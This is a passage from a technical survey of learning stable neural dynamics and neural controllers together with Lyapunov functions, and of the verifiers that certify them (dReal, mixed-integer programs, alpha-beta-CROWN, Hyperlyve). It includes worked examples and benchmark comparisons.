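(|∇V|²·f̂ − L·∇V) / (|∇V|² + ε)

wherever L is at least 1/s, for a chosen s. For smaller positive L the correction sets in gradually, and where L is zero or negative the proposal stands. In the example with ε = 0.01, the velocity at x = 0.01 falls from 25 to 3.4. That is still far from the true value, but it is finite.

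At a critical point this velocity is zero, so the state can get stuck. The theorem therefore guarantees only that trajectories approach either an unwanted critical point or the set where V ≤ 1/(sα), not that they reach an attractor. In the handwriting experiments, s was 20 and α was 0.001, so the set was V ≤ 50. The size of this region depends on the scale of the learned V, which is unknown before training.

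Those experiments mostly compared StableNODE with Manek and Kolter's model on curves with one end point. StableNODE's median error was lower on one measure and higher on another. The comparison doesn't test the new correction, because both models used a convex V and they differed in training loss and solver. In a separate test with two attractors, trajectories reached the correct one, but the fit was somewhat worse.

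Sochopoulos and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube from a single camera image, with five attractors around the area where the cube could lie. The arm succeeded in about 91% of trials after 120 demonstrations and in 74% after six. It grasps the cube on its way to an attractor, so stability doesn't guarantee success. In the failed trials, the arm still approached one of the attractors.

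### Stability inside a bounded region

Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, keep a single attractor but no longer require every state to converge to it. They argue that globally stable models fit poorly at the edge of the region of attraction. Trajectories there run along the edge, so the Lyapunov function V should stay constant, but the projection forces it to decrease at the rate αV.

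Their model instead requires V to fall at the rate ω(x)·(1 − V²), where a network learns the positive function ω. The required decrease goes to zero as V approaches 1, and the region of attraction is exactly the set where V < 1. The system dx/dt = −x + x³, which no globally stable model can fit, satisfies this condition without correction. With V = x², V falls at the rate 2x²(1 − x²), which equals ω·(1 − V²) for ω = 2x²/(1 + x²).

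Harting and colleagues prove that such models can approximate any sufficiently smooth system that has an exponentially stable equilibrium, throughout the equilibrium's region of attraction. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them. If it doesn't, the set V < 1 is still the model's exact region of attraction, but it can differ from the real system's.

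## Learning a controller together with its Lyapunov function

We can draw conclusions about the real system from a model that is stable by design only if we can bound the model's error. Often engineers know the system's equations but lack a good controller. They can then train a controller network π, which sets the control input u = π(x), together with a second network V, which serves as a Lyapunov function for the closed loop x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). V must fit the current π, because every change to π also changes the closed-loop trajectories along which V must decrease.

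The usual test problems are small, with two to six state variables: balancing a pendulum upright with a motor (two), keeping a vehicle on a circular path (two), balancing a pole on a cart (four), and making a "2D quadrotor", a drone that moves in a vertical plane, hover in place (six).

### Fixing the equilibrium first

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build part of the requirement into both networks. Let x* be the desired state and u* the input that holds the system there. With networks φ and ψ, they use

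π(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*)

V(x) = |ψ(x) − ψ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

Here "clamp" limits the output to the motor's range, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For any weights, π(x*) = u*, V(x*) = 0, and V is positive everywhere else, so only the decrease condition has to be trained for and proved.

It is easy to get π(x*) wrong. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the code of Chang and colleagues forces the steering input to zero at the desired state in the path-tracking task. A vehicle has to keep steering to stay on a circle, so that state was not an equilibrium and could not have a Lyapunov function. They found similar errors in the published controllers of a later method. One of these controllers, for a mass on a line, outputs an acceleration of 0.37 when the mass is at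 rest at its target. A verifier that skips a small ball around the equilibrium can miss such an error.

### The counterexample-guided loop

The version that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use has five stages.

1. Train π to imitate a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear controller that minimises a quadratic cost for the linearised system.
2. Hold π fixed and train V on sampled states to reduce the Lyapunov risk, the penalty on violations of the decrease condition.
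3. Search for states where V rises, and add them to the training data.
4. Train π and V together, repeating the search every ten passes.
5. Submit both to a verifier. If it returns violating states, keep them in the training data for good and go back to stage 4.

The first stage uses LQR because a random controller usually makes the closed loop unstable. But LQR ignores limits on the input. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) shows that when torque is limited, the controller cannot stop a pendulum from falling once it passes a certain angle. If the training region includes such states, stage 2 cannot succeed, because no V keeps decreasing along a trajectory that never returns to the equilibrium. Violations accumulate until stage 4 improves the controller, which it may never do.

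Stage 3 uses gradient ascent from random states, moving each one in the direction that increases V(f(x)) − V(x) fastest and putting it back at the edge if it leaves the region. This takes little compute, but it finds only local maxima. For f(x) = 0.5x + x³ and V(x) = x² on the interval [−1, 1], V rises wherever |x| is above 0.707. A search that starts at 0.6 climbs to 1, where V rises by 1.25. One that starts within 0.517 of zero moves back to zero and finds no violation. In one dimension a few more starts solve the problem, but in six dimensions thousands of starts can miss a small region of violations.

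Retraining can also create new violations where V used to decrease, so the loop keeps old counterexamples. The verifier can fail to verify a correct V because it computes only an upper bound on the change in V over each cell of the region. In the pendulum experiments of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, the loop needed between one and about nine rounds on average, depending on the form of V. One run out of thirty had not produced a proof after 15 minutes.

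### Why the certified set belongs to the region of attraction

Suppose the verifier has checked a closed box B around the equilibrium. Let S be the set of states in B where V is below some value ρ, and suppose that for every x in S

- V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1
- f(x) is in B.

Then S lies in the region of attraction. For any x in S, the next state is in B by the second condition, and V is still below ρ there by the first, so the next state is also in S. By induction, the trajectory never leaves S, and V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ·V(x(0)), which goes to zero.

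Since B is closed and bounded and V is zero only at the equilibrium, the state itself converges to the equilibrium, as in the proof of the direct method.

There are two ways to rule out a one-step escape. Yang and colleagues have the verifier check directly that f(x) is in B. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, following Wu and colleagues, find a larger box that contains every state reachable from B in one step, then choose ρ below the smallest value of V in the ring between the two boxes. A step from S lowers V, so it cannot end in the ring.

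Earlier methods used neither precaution. They required V to fall throughout B and set ρ to the smallest value of V on B's boundary. Yang and colleagues object that trajectories might leave the resulting set. If f is continuous, they can leave only if the set has several pieces. Within the piece around the equilibrium, a path leads from the equilibrium to any state x, and f maps this path to another continuous path that starts at the equilibrium. To leave the piece, the second path would have to cross a point where V equals ρ, but V is below ρ everywhere on it.

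The older rule requires V to decrease throughout B, which may be impossible. For example, the map f(x) = 0.5x + x³ has equilibria at ±0.707, where V cannot decrease, so no V satisfies the rule on B = [−1, 1]. If V only has to decrease where it is below ρ, then V(x) = x² satisfies the condition with ρ = 0.49 and κ = 0.01.

The older rule also requires the certified set to fit inside the box without crossing its boundary. Yang and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) with V(x) = |x|² on the square [−1, 1]². The older rule certifies the inscribed disc, which covers 79% of the square, and the new one certifies the whole square. The inscribed ball fills only 8% of the box in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

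### From a fixed controller to a learned one

Richards and colleagues kept the controller fixed and learned only V, as the squared length of a network's output. Their method first certifies a small sublevel set by checking a grid, then simulates trajectories from states just outside it. States whose trajectories end up in the certified set must also belong to the region of attraction, so the method trains V to be below 1 at these states and above 1 at the others, with a heavy penalty where V rises. It then certifies the new sublevel set and repeats. The certified set can shrink as well as grow, and it is not guaranteed to approach the full region of attraction.

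On the pendulum, the learned set covered most of the region, more than either the LQR ellipse or the sublevel set of a sixth-degree polynomial. The comparison with the polynomial is unfair because the solver computed the polynomial for a pendulum without a torque limit.

Chang and colleagues searched for the controller and Lyapunov function together, using a solver to find counterexamples to the continuous-time conditions. Yang and colleagues report that this method had difficulty with systems of more than two state variables. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) moved to discrete time and wrote the conditions as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it either proves that the conditions hold or finds the worst violations. They either added these violations to the training set or reduced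 the worst one directly by gradient descent. Their solver required the dynamics to be piecewise linear.

Wu and colleagues removed that restriction by bounding a general nonlinear f between linear functions on each cell, and they introduced the low-compute gradient search. They reported stable controllers for the cart-pole and for a planar aircraft with six state variables. Yang and colleagues later found that the verification for the aircraft had skipped parts of the region, and training failed once they corrected the code.

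Yang and colleagues contributed the condition restricted to the sublevel set. It certified larger regions for the pendulum and path-tracking networks that Wu and colleagues had already trained, without retraining them. On the quadrotor, gradient search kept finding violations of the older condition, but it was enough to guide training under the new one, and the verifier ran only after training.

They also handled controllers that receive sensor readings instead of the full state. A third network, the observer, estimates the state. The estimation error is added to the closed loop's state, which doubles the number of variables. Their hardest example, with eight variables, is a quadrotor that flies at constant height using six laser range measurements.

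However, a sublevel-set condition can be satisfied trivially. If V is at least ρ almost everywhere, S contains almost no states where the condition could be violated. Yang and colleagues therefore use LQR solutions to guide their choice of states that the certified set should contain, and add a penalty when V exceeds ρ at those states.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

A network with no remaining counterexamples can still be hard to verify. The verifier computes upper bounds on the violation over whole boxes of states, and these bounds can be positive even when V decreases at every state in the box.

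With f(x) = 0.5x + x³ and V(x) = x², V falls by at least 0.058 in one step from any x between 0.3 and 0.5. A crude bound subtracts the smallest V before the step (0.09, at x = 0.3) from the largest V after it (0.141, from x = 0.5). The result is 0.051, which does not rule out a rise. Splitting the interval at 0.4 gives bounds of −0.020 and −0.019, which proves the decrease on both halves. Branch-and-bound splits intervals, or boxes in higher dimensions, until the bounds are good enough. The number of boxes can become enormous with more dimensions and looser bounds.

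Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, put these bounds into the training loss. The bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, so gradient descent can lower them directly. The training data are boxes that together cover the whole region B, and each box contributes

ReLU(bound on the violation + ε) + λ·ReLU(worst violation found + ε)

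The second term uses gradient search and removes most real violations early on. A further term keeps S from collapsing by pushing V down whenever too few random states have V below ρ. Unlike the method of Yang and colleagues, this approach needs no LQR solution to pick the states.

After each pass through the data, the method splits every box whose bound is still positive. It halves each one along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss. This concentrates effort on the hard parts of the region. For the quadrotor, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6% needed no further splitting. The verifier starts from these boxes and finishes checking the rest.

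| System | Certified volume, Yang and colleagues | Certified volume, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 239 | 505 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Quadrotor, full state | 3.29 | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, sensor readings | 6.7·10⁻⁹ | 1.1·10⁻⁶ |

Verification was also faster. It took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours for the quadrotor with full state, and 0.8 hours instead of 8.9 for the quadrotor with sensor readings. The 0.8-hour result was only possible when the verifier started from the training boxes. Without them, verification had not finished after 12 hours.

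In high dimensions, volume grows quickly with width. A region with eight variables grows 164-fold, as in the last row, if it becomes 1.9 times as wide in every direction. The larger region still fills only about 0.1% of the box.

### Zubov's equation and a growing domain

The other methods since Chang and colleagues all search for V inside a region chosen in advance. If this region is too small, it limits the region of attraction they can find, and if it is too large, training fails. Li and colleagues let the region grow during training. They work in continuous time and use Zubov's theorem, which describes the exact region of attraction rather than a part of it.

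An ordinary Lyapunov function only has to fall. Zubov's function W has to fall at a prescribed rate,

∇W(x)ᵀf(x) = −Ψ(x)·(1 − W(x))

where f is the velocity in the closed loop and Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium. W is zero at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of some set A. If such a W exists, A is exactly the region of attraction. The stable-by-design model of Harting and colleagues has a decrease condition of this type, but Li and colleagues use the equation as a training target for a controller and its Lyapunov function.

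One solution of Zubov's equation is W(x) = tanh(a·I(x)), where a > 0 and I(x) is the integral of |x(t)|ᵖ over the whole trajectory that starts at x, for a chosen power p. Along the trajectory, I decreases at the rate |x|ᵖ, so by the chain rule W decreases at the rate a·|x|ᵖ·(1 − W²). This is Zubov's equation with Ψ = a·|x|ᵖ·(1 + W). If the trajectory from x never converges, I(x) is infinite and W(x) is 1.

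For dx/dt = −x + x³, with p = 2 and a = 1, the integral works out to −½·ln(1 − x²), and

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²)

This is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and exactly 1 at x = ±1, the true edge of the region of attraction.

Simulating every trajectory to its end would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate only a short time T and let the network supply the rest:

W(x) = tanh(a·∫₀ᵀ|x(t)|ᵖ dt + artanh W(x(T)))

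They train the network for W to match this value and to satisfy Zubov's equation. At the same time, they train the controller to make W fall as fast as possible.

The choice of training states matters just as much. Training only on states outside the region of attraction tends to shrink the learned region to a point, while states inside it do not push the learned region to grow. Random samples rarely provide both. If the region of attraction spans half the box along each axis, it contains one random state in 64 with six variables and one in 4,096 with twelve. For the cart-pole, the region that Li and colleagues found filled less than 1% of the training box. They therefore use gradient descent to move half of the random states into the set where W is below a threshold close to 1, and the other half to where W is nearly 1.

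The box starts small. From time to time, the method simulates trajectories from the current estimate of the region and enlarges the box to contain all the trajectories that converge. It then adds a margin so that the box can still grow when trajectories move straight toward the equilibrium. A second stage runs the usual counterexample loop to remove the remaining violations.

Both stages were necessary on the cart-pole and the quadrotor. With random samples instead of guided ones, or with the counterexample loop alone, every run failed, even on simulated trajectories. After the first stage alone, all the sampled trajectories converged, but gradient search still found violations. After both stages, gradient search found none.

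The table compares mean volumes from the team's own runs of each method. The second column lists the volume of the fixed box in the paper by Shi and colleagues.

| System | Fixed box | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 576 | 71 | 488 | 2,947 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 36 | 24 | 15 | 122 |
| Cart-pole | 16 | – | 0.93 | 306 |
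| Quadrotor, full state | 5,429 | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million |

A method confined to a box cannot certify a region larger than the box, and every figure in the last column exceeds the size of the box. On the pendulum, Shi and colleagues had already certified most of their box, so the gain comes mainly from the growing domain. On the cart-pole, they had certified only 6% of the box, and only one run in five succeeded, so better training must account for part of the difference.

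The last column also mixes different kinds of evidence. The first three entries rest on formal proofs, while the quadrotor entry rests only on a strong gradient search that found no violation. The proofs establish slightly less than asymptotic stability because W is not exactly zero at the equilibrium. They show that trajectories enter a small sublevel set around the equilibrium and stay there, but not how they behave inside it.

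The hardest test was a drone in three-dimensional space, with twelve state variables. Longer gradient searches kept finding violations, however long the second stage ran. In simulation, however, all of the more than one million sampled trajectories converged under the controller. Failures must therefore be very rare among such starting states, but the simulations are not a Lyapunov proof, and the trained W is not a valid Lyapunov function on that region.

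### When the equations are only approximately right

The whole procedure assumes a known f. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow an unknown disturbance whose size at state x is at most ε(x). The worst disturbance pushes the state straight up the slope of V, so they require

∇Vᵀf + |∇Vᵀ G|·ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

where the matrix G describes how the disturbance enters the system and ω is positive away from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium this may be impossible. For dx/dt = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.1 and V = x², V is sure to fall only where |x| is above 0.1. The condition therefore applies only outside a small ball, and the theorem guarantees that the state ends up within a certain distance of the equilibrium, not that it converges.

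Model error can also be treated as a disturbance if there is a reliable bound on it. If the bound holds with 95% confidence, so does the guarantee. Wei and colleagues also start from LQR and report that removing all violations at the sampled states takes tuning. A common approach is to start with large margins in the loss and gradually reduce them.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that the velocity is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. With exact measurements from sufficiently varied states and inputs, linear algebra recovers the weights, and the counterexample loop can run on the recovered system. For noisy measurements, they require V to decrease for every model consistent with the data. In the neighbourhood of the equilibrium that verifiers have to leave out, they analyse the linearised system separately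 and bound the remainder, which restores a proof of asymptotic stability. All these results depend on the known functions including every term of the real system.

### Neural and quadratic Lyapunov functions compared

The sublevel sets of a quadratic V = xᵀPx are always ellipses. A neural V allows other shapes, but it is harder to train and to verify. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested whether the extra freedom helps by training the same kind of neural controller with five neural forms of V and with a fixed quadratic one, five times each.

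The most successful neural form was the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet, which sets V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|². The network G scales the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν, here 0.5 and 2, so V lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|². Two other forms use input-convex networks, and two use ordinary ones. In the table, "L1" and "L2" mark forms with an added term in the absolute values or the squares of the state's entries, respectively.

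After proving the decrease condition in the training box, they expanded the region without retraining by verifying one ring after another around the box until a proof failed. These are the mean certified areas before and after the expansion.

| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
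| Convex, L1 | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Convex, L2 | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

On the pendulum, PLNet certified more than twice the area of the quadratic V. On path tracking, PLNet's lead was small, and after expansion the quadratic V had more than twice PLNet's area. The other four neural forms did worse than the quadratic one in every column. The quadratic V also took the least total time on both systems, and its controller passed verification in the first round every time.

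The quadratic V probably did better than PLNet on path tracking because its level sets have the same shape at every distance from the equilibrium, so if it works inside the training box, it has a fair chance of working outside it. Training shapes a neural V only in the box and a margin around it. The verified box grew from a half-width of 3 to an average of 6.4 with the quadratic V, but only to 4.0 with PLNet.

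Greater flexibility alone doesn't explain even PLNet's success on the pendulum. In single runs with μ fixed at 0.5, lowering ν from 16 to 1 raised the area before expansion from 64 to 262. A smaller ν gives the network less freedom and makes its sublevel sets rounder, so they fill more of a square box. The sets can't be exact circles, though. In this discretised model, a pendulum that is momentarily at rest has the same angle one time step later, so V = |x|² can't fall there.

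A neural controller doesn't require a neural V, and for systems like these it makes sense to try a quadratic one first. Yang and colleagues' method also allows a quadratic V with a trainable matrix. Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept their matrix fixed, so a trained quadratic V might have done even better. A neural V has more to offer when the region of attraction is far from elliptical, as in Richards and colleagues' pendulum experiment, but the evidence here comes from two systems with two variables each.

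The form of V may also matter less than the rest of the method. For a pendulum with the same torque limit and training box, Shi and colleagues certified an area of 505, nearly four times PLNet's average before expansion. They trained on the verifier's bounds and allowed their certified set to touch the edge of the box.

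## Checking a learned Lyapunov function over a whole region

A gradient search that finds no violation doesn't prove that V falls everywhere, because it checks only finitely many of the region's infinitely many states. A verifier turns the decrease condition into an optimisation problem. Let D(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x) be the change in V over one step. If the largest value of D in the region is negative, V falls at every state there. The verifier can prove this without finding the exact maximum, by showing that some upper bound on D is below zero.

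A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a violating state.

### An example with two ReLUs

Consider a closed loop with one state variable,

f(x) = 0.5x + 1.4·(ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6))

Without the ReLU terms, the state would halve at every step. A badly designed controller pushes it outwards, with a force that sets in at 0.4 and levels off at 0.6. Take V(x) = |x|. For negative x both ReLUs are off and V halves, so only positive states need checking. There f(x) is positive too, and

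D(x) = −0.5x + 1.4·(ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6))

The region to check runs from x = 0.1 to x = 1, which leaves out the states closest to the equilibrium. D is −0.05 at x = 0.1, −0.2 at 0.4, −0.02 at 0.6 and −0.22 at 1, and is linear between these points. V therefore decreases everywhere in the region, though only slightly at 0.6. We can check this by hand with two ReLUs, but a verifier needs a method that still works with hundreds.

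### Logical solvers with a tolerance

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for numbers that make a logical formula true. To check the decrease condition, we have it search for a violation, here an x between 0.1 and 1 with D(x) ≥ 0. The solver dReal, which many papers on neural Lyapunov functions use, cuts the region into small boxes, computes a range for D on each and discards the boxes where D stays below zero. If no box remains, there is no violation.

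No program can exactly decide every formula that contains functions such as sine, so dReal works with a tolerance δ. If it rules out a violation, the proof is valid, but if it reports a possible violation, that guarantees only that D(x) ≥ −δ somewhere. With δ = 0.001, dReal would prove the example. With δ = 0.05, it could wrongly report a violation at x = 0.6, where V falls by 0.02.

The main drawback is speed. Wei and colleagues report that dReal ran for more than an hour in two of four trials with an inverted pendulum and in three of four with a three-variable system. Their specialised check of the decrease condition took less than a second on the pendulum.

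### One binary variable per ReLU

A mixed-integer program describes each ReLU with linear inequalities and a binary variable b, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. In the example, x − 0.4 lies between −0.3 and 0.6, so z = ReLU(x − 0.4) becomes

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ x − 0.4
- z ≤ 0.6·b
- z ≤ x − 0.4 + 0.3·(1 − b)

These constraints force z to be 0 when b = 0 and x − 0.4 when b = 1. The second ReLU gets its own variable, and the solver then maximises D.

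Trying every combination of binary variables would take 2ᵏ attempts for k ReLUs. The solver instead starts by letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1, giving an easy linear program whose maximum is at least the true one. In the example this maximum is 0.167, which is too high to prove that the true maximum is negative. The solver then fixes one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solves both, and repeats, dropping every branch whose upper bound is no higher than the best value found so far. It ends with the exact maximum of −0.02 at x = 0.6.

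This method requires V, the controller and the dynamics to be piecewise linear. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, add that such solvers make little use of graphics processors and handle only relatively shallow networks.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Their own verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, finds a linear function that is never below D on each branch, instead of solving a program. To get this function, it encloses every nonlinear operation between two straight lines (planes, with more variables) and carries these through the whole calculation. The maximum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it takes almost no time to compute.

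On the region from 0.1 to 1, the first ReLU lies below the line (2/3)·(x − 0.1). The second lies above the line λ·(x − 0.6) for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Therefore

D(x) ≤ −0.5x + 1.4·(2/3)·(x − 0.1) − 1.4·λ·(x − 0.6)

The best choice, λ ≈ 0.31, gives a bound of 0.167, the same as the relaxed linear program gives. A positive bound is inconclusive, so the verifier splits the region, for example at 0.55. In the left part the second ReLU is always off, and the bound drops to −0.05. In the right part the first ReLU is always on, and λ ≈ 0.64 gives a bound of −0.02. Both bounds are negative, which completes the proof.

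If the verifier had used λ = 1 in the right half, the bound would have been +0.005, and it would have had to split again. The "alpha" in the name stands for these slopes, which the program tunes by gradient steps. Instead of cutting the box, the program can also split on whether a ReLU is on or off, and the "beta" variables include that condition in the bound. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. The method also works with smooth functions such as the sine, so the dynamics need not be piecewise linear.

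### How far to trust each answer

All three methods are sound in exact arithmetic, but they differ in the other answers they can give.

| Method | If it reports a violation | Does it always finish? |
|---|---|---|
| dReal | D is at least −δ somewhere | Yes, on a bounded region |
| Mixed-integer program | The violation is real | Yes, for piecewise-linear systems |
| Branch-and-bound | The violation is real, if the program evaluates D at the state | Yes for ReLU networks if it splits on every ReLU. For smooth functions it may run forever if the maximum of D is exactly zero |

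If we raise the controller's gain from 1.4 to 2, D(0.6) becomes +0.1, and all three methods can find the violation.

A verifier that is sound on paper can still report an incorrect proof, because real programs round numbers and contain bugs. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition checks for such errors with problems whose answers the organisers know. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the 2026 main track, the tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one.

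### The Lyapunov benchmark in the competitions

The same competition includes a Lyapunov benchmark proposed by the alpha-beta-CROWN team. It uses a controller and a Lyapunov function V for the 2D quadrotor, trained with the method of Shi and colleagues. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations so that tools that don't support sine can take part. Each of the 80 problems covers one randomly chosen ring of states, where V lies between two values. The time limits total 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per problem.

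Kaulen and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that alpha-beta-CROWN was the only tool with a result on this benchmark in 2025. It solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. In 2026 a new tool, Vibecheck, matched this result. Its two developers built it in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

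| Tool, 2026 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 8 |

NNV and PyRAT found most of the violations but completed no proofs, which shows how much harder it is to prove that no violation exists than to find one. A proof in this benchmark also applies only to the network that imitates the drone, not to the drone's real equations.

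### Hyperlyve: one affine piece at a time

General verifiers bound V and the dynamics together, and the errors of the two compound. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026) treats the two separately. It works in continuous time and uses a ReLU network for V, which divides the state space into polytopes (bounded pieces with flat sides). On each polytope, V is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

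Hyperlyve starts from one piece, finds its sides, and crosses each side into the neighbouring piece, repeating this until it has visited every piece. Crossing a side switches at least one ReLU on or off, so the list of active ReLUs identifies each piece. In a deep network, the second layer divides each piece of the first layer independently, so many processor cores can work in parallel. For one network with eight inputs, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes, while two other tools reached a one-hour time limit.

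An affine function on a polytope takes its smallest value at a corner, so to check that V is positive, it is enough to evaluate it at every corner except the equilibrium. The equilibrium must be a corner, because an affine function can't have an isolated minimum inside a piece. The design guarantees this by setting the biases of the first layer to zero, so that all of that layer's dividing planes pass through the equilibrium.

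On each piece, V has a constant gradient w, so its rate of change, w·f(x), is nonlinear only through f. To check the decrease condition, Hyperlyve computes a linear upper bound on this rate over a box around the piece. If the bound isn't negative throughout the box, Hyperlyve uses a linear program to find the bound's maximum over the piece alone. If that maximum isn't negative either, Hyperlyve halves the box and repeats the check.

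The system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y from earlier has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane, but V = |x| + |y| works on the square [−1, 1]². This V has four pieces, one per quadrant. In the quadrant where x and y are positive, w = (1, 1) and V changes at the rate −x + xy − y, which is negative throughout the square except at zero. The same is true of the rates in the other quadrants. At (3, 2), however, the rate is +1, so this V fails on any larger square that contains that point. Hyperlyve found a Lyapunov function with 73 pieces for [−10, 10]².

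When a candidate fails, Hyperlyve returns a violating state from every piece that contains one, and training continues on all of these states. For an early candidate in a three-variable system, Hyperlyve, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each found a first violation in about two seconds. Hyperlyve found another 220 violations in the next ten seconds.

### A gap between the definition and the test

Yarbrough and colleagues define a "weak" Lyapunov function, whose rate of change may be zero, but their test requires a strictly negative rate inside every piece. A V whose rate of change is zero at one state inside a piece can therefore meet the definition and still fail the test. They overlook this case in their theorem that Hyperlyve is complete.

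A rate of zero would normally prove only stability, not convergence. The paper argues that strict decrease inside the pieces is enough for convergence, even if V stays constant on the borders. To keep V constant, a trajectory would have to stay on the borders forever. The borders are straight, so a closed path along them has sharp corners, which a trajectory of a smooth system can't have.

This argument works in the plane but not with three variables, where the border between two pieces can be a flat face containing a smooth circular orbit. V can then decrease at every point not on the circle while a state on the circle goes round it forever. The certificates don't depend on the argument, because a negative bound on a piece also holds on its borders.

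### How hard the checking problem is

The paper also proves that checking positivity and checking the decrease condition are both co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a single state that violates the condition. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Therefore, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

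Positivity is easy to check once we know all the corners, so the hard part is finding the pieces, whose number can grow exponentially. The decrease condition can be hard to check even on a single piece. The proof uses Murty and Kabadi's result that deciding whether a quadratic function reaches zero anywhere on a polytope is NP-complete. The claim that the problem is in co-NP also requires that we can evaluate f exactly at a violating state, which isn't guaranteed for every smooth f.

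These are worst-case results. Checking a fixed V on a bounded region is still much easier than deciding global stability, which is undecidable for several classes of systems.

### Timings, and the ten-dimensional epidemic

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with Fossil and LyZNet, which both rely on dReal, and with the two-stage method that Li, Zhong and colleagues published in 2025. The two-stage method uses Zubov's equation and alpha-beta-CROWN. Every run had a limit of one hour. The table gives average times in seconds, including training.

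| System | Variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No polynomial V, square region | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| No polynomial V, region ten times as wide | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system, non-chaotic settings | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 |
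| Epidemic | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
| Epidemic | 4 | 3.1 | timeout | not run | 6.3 |
| Epidemic | 7 | 642 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

Hyperlyve took 77 seconds on the ten-variable epidemic model. Fossil, the only one of the three competing methods tested on that model, timed out, as it did with eight and nine variables. LyZNet had timed out with four, so the team didn't run it on larger models. The two-stage method can't handle this region because the equilibrium lies at its corner.

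In a second comparison, all verifiers checked the same trained V. Hyperlyve checked the epidemic models with seven to ten variables in about three seconds each, so most of the 77 seconds probably went into training. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck timed out on these models, even with a graphics processor. They also timed out on the robot arm, which Hyperlyve checked in 143 seconds. On the Lorenz system, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds and Hyperlyve took 11.7.

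The epidemic is a relatively easy problem for one with ten variables. Each variable is the infection level at one place in a network, between 0 and 1. No level can be negative, so a weighted sum of the levels can serve as V. If all eigenvalues of the linearised model have negative real parts, suitable positive weights exist, and the nonlinear term only makes the sum fall faster. One affine piece would therefore be enough. Hyperlyve's V had 107 pieces for the epidemic, compared with 3,010 for the robot arm, which has only four variables and took 53 minutes.

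The paper also counts the whole box as certified, and argues that it therefore usually certifies a larger volume than tools that certify a region of attraction. But V can decrease everywhere in a box even though some trajectories leave it. In the system without a polynomial V, the state (10, 10) has dx/dt = 90, which takes it out of the square. Only the sublevel sets of V that fit inside the box are certain to belong to the region of attraction. In the epidemic model, trajectories can't leave the box, so the claim holds for every starting state, except that the check leaves out a tiny zone around the equilibrium.

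### The excluded zone around the equilibrium

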